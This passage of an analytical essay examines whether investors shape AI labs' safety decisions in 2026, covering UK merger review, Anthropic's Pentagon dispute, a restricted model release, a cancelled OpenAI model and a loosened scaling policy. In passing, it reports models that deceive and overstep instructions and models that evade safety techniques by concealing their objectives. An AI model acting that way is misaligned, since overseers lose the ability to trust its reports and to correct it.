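The Amazon case ended because the partnership fell below the CMA's size threshold, but it would probably exceed the threshold today. The CMA can now review a deal if the target's British sales exceed £100 million. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would pass that mark if only about 0.2% of its sales were in Britain. The CMA can also now review deals in which one company has more than £350 million of British sales and at least a third of some British market, even if the other company is small.

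The deadline is a bigger obstacle, because the CMA generally has four months after a deal takes effect or becomes public to refer it for a full investigation. Buying more shares doesn't start a new four-month period unless it gives the buyer a higher level of control. If Amazon already had material influence over Anthropic in 2024, it could keep adding to its stake, as Microsoft did at OpenAI, without a new review until it reached de facto control.

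The British government also plans to narrow the tests. It consulted on the changes in *Refining our competition regime*, and in May 2026 it included a Competition Reform Bill in its legislative programme, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* (2026). Conventus Law explains that the proposals would replace the CMA's open-ended list of factors for material influence with an exhaustive one. Investors could more easily predict which deals the CMA could review, but the CMA could no longer act on forms of influence missing from the list.

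## Costly safety decisions in 2026 and what investors did

The competition authorities mostly asked what an investor or supplier could do to a lab. Another way to test influence is to look at outcomes. If a lab makes a safety decision that costs its investors money and keeps it despite their objections, their control over that decision is limited. In 2026 Anthropic refused to lift two limits on military use of Claude and held back its strongest model, and OpenAI cancelled a release. Anthropic also loosened a safety commitment. That case matters here because a list of only costly decisions would leave out cases where a lab chose the cheaper course.

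### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic was the first of the leading labs to work with classified US government information, through Amazon's cloud. Its contract with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" instead. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that defence officials called the two exceptions unnecessary because the law already forbade such uses. *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, confirm that they were arguing about these limits, not access to Claude.

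On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and repeated an ultimatum. Fortune (2026) reported that if Anthropic didn't comply by that Friday, it would lose its $200 million contract and Hegseth would label it a "supply-chain risk", which would bar any company doing business with the department from using its models. Amodei refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours.

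The label was a much bigger danger than the loss of the contract, which was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Business customers provided about 80% of revenue, which was then running at about $19 billion a year. Losing a tenth of the revenue from those customers would have cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the value of the contract. The $60 billion in Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) is the total that more than 200 investors had put into the company, half of it in February alone. It is the most they could have lost of their original money, not an estimate of the likely damage.

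Investors pressed for a settlement. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes talks between Amodei and major backers, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors also called people they knew in the administration. Several were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

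The investors in Reuters' account wanted a settlement to prevent a ban on Claude at all Pentagon contractors, but they didn't necessarily want Anthropic to surrender. They told its executives that they still supported the company, and some thought Amodei would alienate employees and customers who admired the refusal if he appeared to give in.

Investors also disagreed with each other. Mathews (2026) interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. When investors disagree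 like this, a chief executive can follow the advice he already agrees with.

Amazon's view mattered more than theirs because of its large stake in Anthropic and its data centres, but it had interests on both sides. Anthropic's use of Trainium chips was important to Amazon's chip business. Amazon also hosted Anthropic's classified work, so a ban on dealing with Anthropic could have forced it to choose between the lab and the Pentagon. When the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side, two people briefed on the meeting told Albergotti. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the department to express concern, but its letter didn't name Anthropic.

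Neither Reuters nor Mathews reports that an investor threatened to withhold money or computing power. A threat to withhold money would have been fairly weak, because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion.

Anthropic kept both limits and sued the government in March. On August 27, federal district judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). She found that officials wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic and could not articulate a basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model.

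That victory was only partial, because on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label by two votes to one. This second label, based on a 2018 law on supply-chain security, bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. By then the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other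 companies' models, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

The wider loss of business that investors feared didn't show up in total sales. Sales more than doubled within a few months of the dispute, from about $4.75 billion a quarter (annual revenue of $19 billion) to about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, although they might have grown faster without it. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion after growth of 45%, which implies the second-quarter figure. In the days after the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store.

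This is the best evidence from 2026 that investors can't simply decide a safety question at Anthropic. They clearly wanted a settlement and had access to the chief executive, but seven months later there was still none. The evidence would be stronger if more of them had asked Amodei to drop the limits, or if any had penalized him for keeping them.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

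In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. The company was worried by a large increase in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. In a June review, Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in exploiting flaws was real, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them.

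Anthropic announced the restriction as a company decision. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could advise on it but could not order it.

Most customers waited about two months for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it lost by waiting. Two-thirds of its second-quarter revenue is about $7.7 billion. If a general release would have raised sales by 10% over those two months, the restriction cost Anthropic roughly $0.8 billion, or less than 3% of what it raised in February.

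Some of Anthropic's investors and suppliers also gained from the restricted release. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the first partners in Project Glasswing, so they could use the model to protect their own products while most of the world could not. Restricting a release also suits a lab that is short of chips, since a powerful model is expensive to run for millions of people. Amazon and Google, which sell Claude to their cloud customers, would also have been embarrassed if criminals had used the model in a major attack.

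The restriction held until Anthropic had a version with safeguards to sell. But investors had good reasons to welcome the restriction, so its survival is little evidence of whether they could have overturned it.

### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The cancellation therefore delayed OpenAI's next major model only briefly, although the company also lost whatever it had spent preparing GPT-6.1 for release.

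Saachi Jain's public explanation relied on the company's own standards, which suggests that managers stopped the model before the Safety and Security Committee had to use its power to halt a release. The committee may still have influenced them, since its earlier requests for delays had met no resistance. Managers have a reason to cancel a weak model if they expect the committee to object to it. Investors can have a similar influence, because managers who expect them to object to holding back a profitable model have a reason to release it.

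Neither Microsoft nor any other investor has publicly objected. They may have had little reason to, since an investor who cared only about OpenAI's profits could have made the same decision. A tendency to deceive and overstep instructions makes a model a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. A company that lets an AI agent work on its accounts or software doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions and hides it.

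A harder test would involve a model that customers like but that mainly endangers other people, such as one that follows instructions perfectly but also gives expert help to someone building a biological weapon. The lab would lose sales by withholding it, while most of the benefit would go to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its managers will cancel a release that has failed their tests, but not what they would do if the interests of investors and the public diverged further.

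### The commitment Anthropic loosened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle models that might cause catastrophic harm. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep its safety measures ahead of their abilities. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest measures are now in the second group. Anthropic still says it would delay development under some conditions, mainly if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public plan for its safety work.

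The company gave three main reasons. First, if it paused alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. Second, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Third, governments had not passed the rules Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage, and the strongest protections against model theft would need a government's help. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

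Technical judgement explains part of the change. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A company with unreliable tests has good reason to replace fixed thresholds with a broader assessment. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, because a lab that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has reason to be more cautious.

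Competition explains the removal much better. It accounts for why Anthropic retained a promise to delay if it is ahead, when a pause would hurt it least. It also fits the prospectus Anthropic gave investors eight months later. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the most advanced AI development on its own, apart from accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and that it wants any further restraint to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that its business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI.

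The case that investors directly pressured Anthropic to change the policy is weak. No public term tied Anthropic's $30 billion funding round to the policy, whereas SoftBank's terms had tied its investment to OpenAI's restructuring. The timing still looks suspicious, because the round closed in the same month as the change, and the board that approves changes to the policy then included a director elected by investors. Pressure from the Pentagon is also an unlikely cause. Its dispute with Anthropic was about how a customer could use Claude, not whether Anthropic would train a stronger model, although the new policy did appear on the day Hegseth met Amodei.

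Investors may still influence safety decisions through competition. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars for its next models can't raise the money if it has fallen far behind, so the fear of losing to rivals is nearly the same as the fear of losing funding. Managers could sincerely cite competition as their reason even if no investor had mentioned funding.

Within a week, Anthropic kept a limit that put its business with its largest group of customers at some risk and gave up a promise that could have stopped its growth. The two commitments may have differed in merit, or a lab may keep its commitments only until they would hurt its business too much, as a pause in training would have. A trust that shareholders can abolish is similarly limited in what it can protect, but here managers apparently applied the limit themselves.

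### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic warned investors who bought its stock in November 2026 that profit might not come first. On the first page of its prospectus, it describes its governance as "novel" and tells buyers that it has a duty to weigh other interests against theirs. In a letter to shareholders, the founders call the company "a deeply values-driven organization", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

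The list of risks takes up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. One risk is that Anthropic's models develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Another is the dispute with the Pentagon, which could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

These warnings allow directors to put safety first but don't require it. A shareholder who later complains about an expensive delay will find it hard to argue that the company concealed the possibility. But the warnings contain no promise to the public that Anthropic will accept any particular loss. Experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come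 if the public benefit "becomes costly".

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to show what such a charter can change. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth, so refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had considered him the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account, though they would also have been free to accept the offer.

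Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. That is plausible for a document meant to sell shares. It is also a small example of managers adapting to what they expect investors to want.

Shareholders have their own reason to want caution, but it has a limit. Anthropic warns that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, so much of the cost could fall on the company. At the offering price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage, shareholders could lose their whole investment and still bear only 22% of the harm, because they aren't liable for the company's debts. Their interest in preventing accidents therefore stops growing once an accident is large enough to destroy the company,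 even though the public has the strongest interest in preventing accidents of that size.

### Why silence proves little

In three of these four cases, outsiders have no evidence that an investor tried to change the decision. This lack of evidence could have several causes, so it doesn't show that investors had no influence.

Managers may anticipate what investors want and act on it before investors ask. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions. It makes investors' influence hard to observe where it is most effective. For example, a lab's managers might consider ten possible delays over several years, with safety benefits worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Each delay costs 3 in lost sales. Managers who ignore investors would approve the seven delays worth more than 3.

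Suppose managers also fear a reaction from investors that would cost the lab another 4. They then approve only the three delays worth more than 7. All three go ahead, and no investor complains, because these are the cases with the strongest arguments. To an outsider, the lab seems to make costly decisions and always keep to them. The investors' whole effect was to stop the other four delays, which outsiders can't see because managers never approved them.

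Investors may also apply pressure in private. Google's side letter with Anthropic was not public for about two years, and Microsoft's messages about OpenAI's new directors came out only because Musk sued. Jassy's concerns about an Anthropic model came out in a news report. In the Pentagon dispute, one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make matters worse. Their public silence was therefore partly Anthropic's choice and had little to do with how they felt.

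The weakness of this evidence can be put in numbers. Suppose you think it equally likely that investors influenced a decision and that they didn't. If they did, outsiders would see no sign of it 90% of the time. If they didn't, outsiders would see no sign 95% of the time, since false rumours sometimes circulate. After seeing nothing, the probability that investors had influence is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 49%

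The lack of any mention of investors in news stories has moved your estimate of the probability that they had influence by about one percentage point. A thorough search of internal documents would tell you much more. If such a search would miss real influence only 40% of the time, finding nothing would lower that probability to about 30%. The British regulator's search of documents about Google and Anthropic is therefore stronger evidence than any number of news stories that don't mention investors.

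A safety decision may also suit investors. Refusing the Pentagon won Anthropic customers and pleased some of its backers, the restricted release of Mythos helped Anthropic's suppliers secure their products, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have been a bad product. An investor with complete control might therefore have allowed all three decisions.

To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need dated records of what the lab's safety staff recommended before managers discussed money and what the lab finally decided. The next table shows what those records would contain in each case.

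| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Private pressure | Staff recommend a delay, an investor contacts managers, and the recommendation changes |
| Anticipated reactions | Managers reject or weaken the recommendation because of funding, with no contact from an investor |
| The decision suits investors | Managers accept the recommendation, and their forecasts show a gain in reputation or sales |
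| Investors have no influence | Managers accept the recommendation despite a forecast loss, and treat similar test results alike whether or not the lab needs money |

One set of records would not be enough to show that managers were anticipating investors' reactions, because managers may not write down their worries about investors, and staff may learn not to recommend what managers always reject. The most informative evidence would be two similar test results, one from when the lab urgently needed money and one from when it didn't. If managers delayed the model only when the lab had plenty of cash, dependence on investors would be a likely reason. If they delayed the model both times, and at least one delay was long, expensive and unknown to the public, neither fear of investors nor a wish for good publicity would explain their decisions well.

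Anthropic may produce such a pair. It has the proceeds of its listing for now but may need investors again after September 2027, and its models will go through safety tests in both periods. The comparison would be imperfect because competition and the tests themselves will change in the meantime. Outsiders could make it only if Anthropic or a court released the staff's original recommendations.
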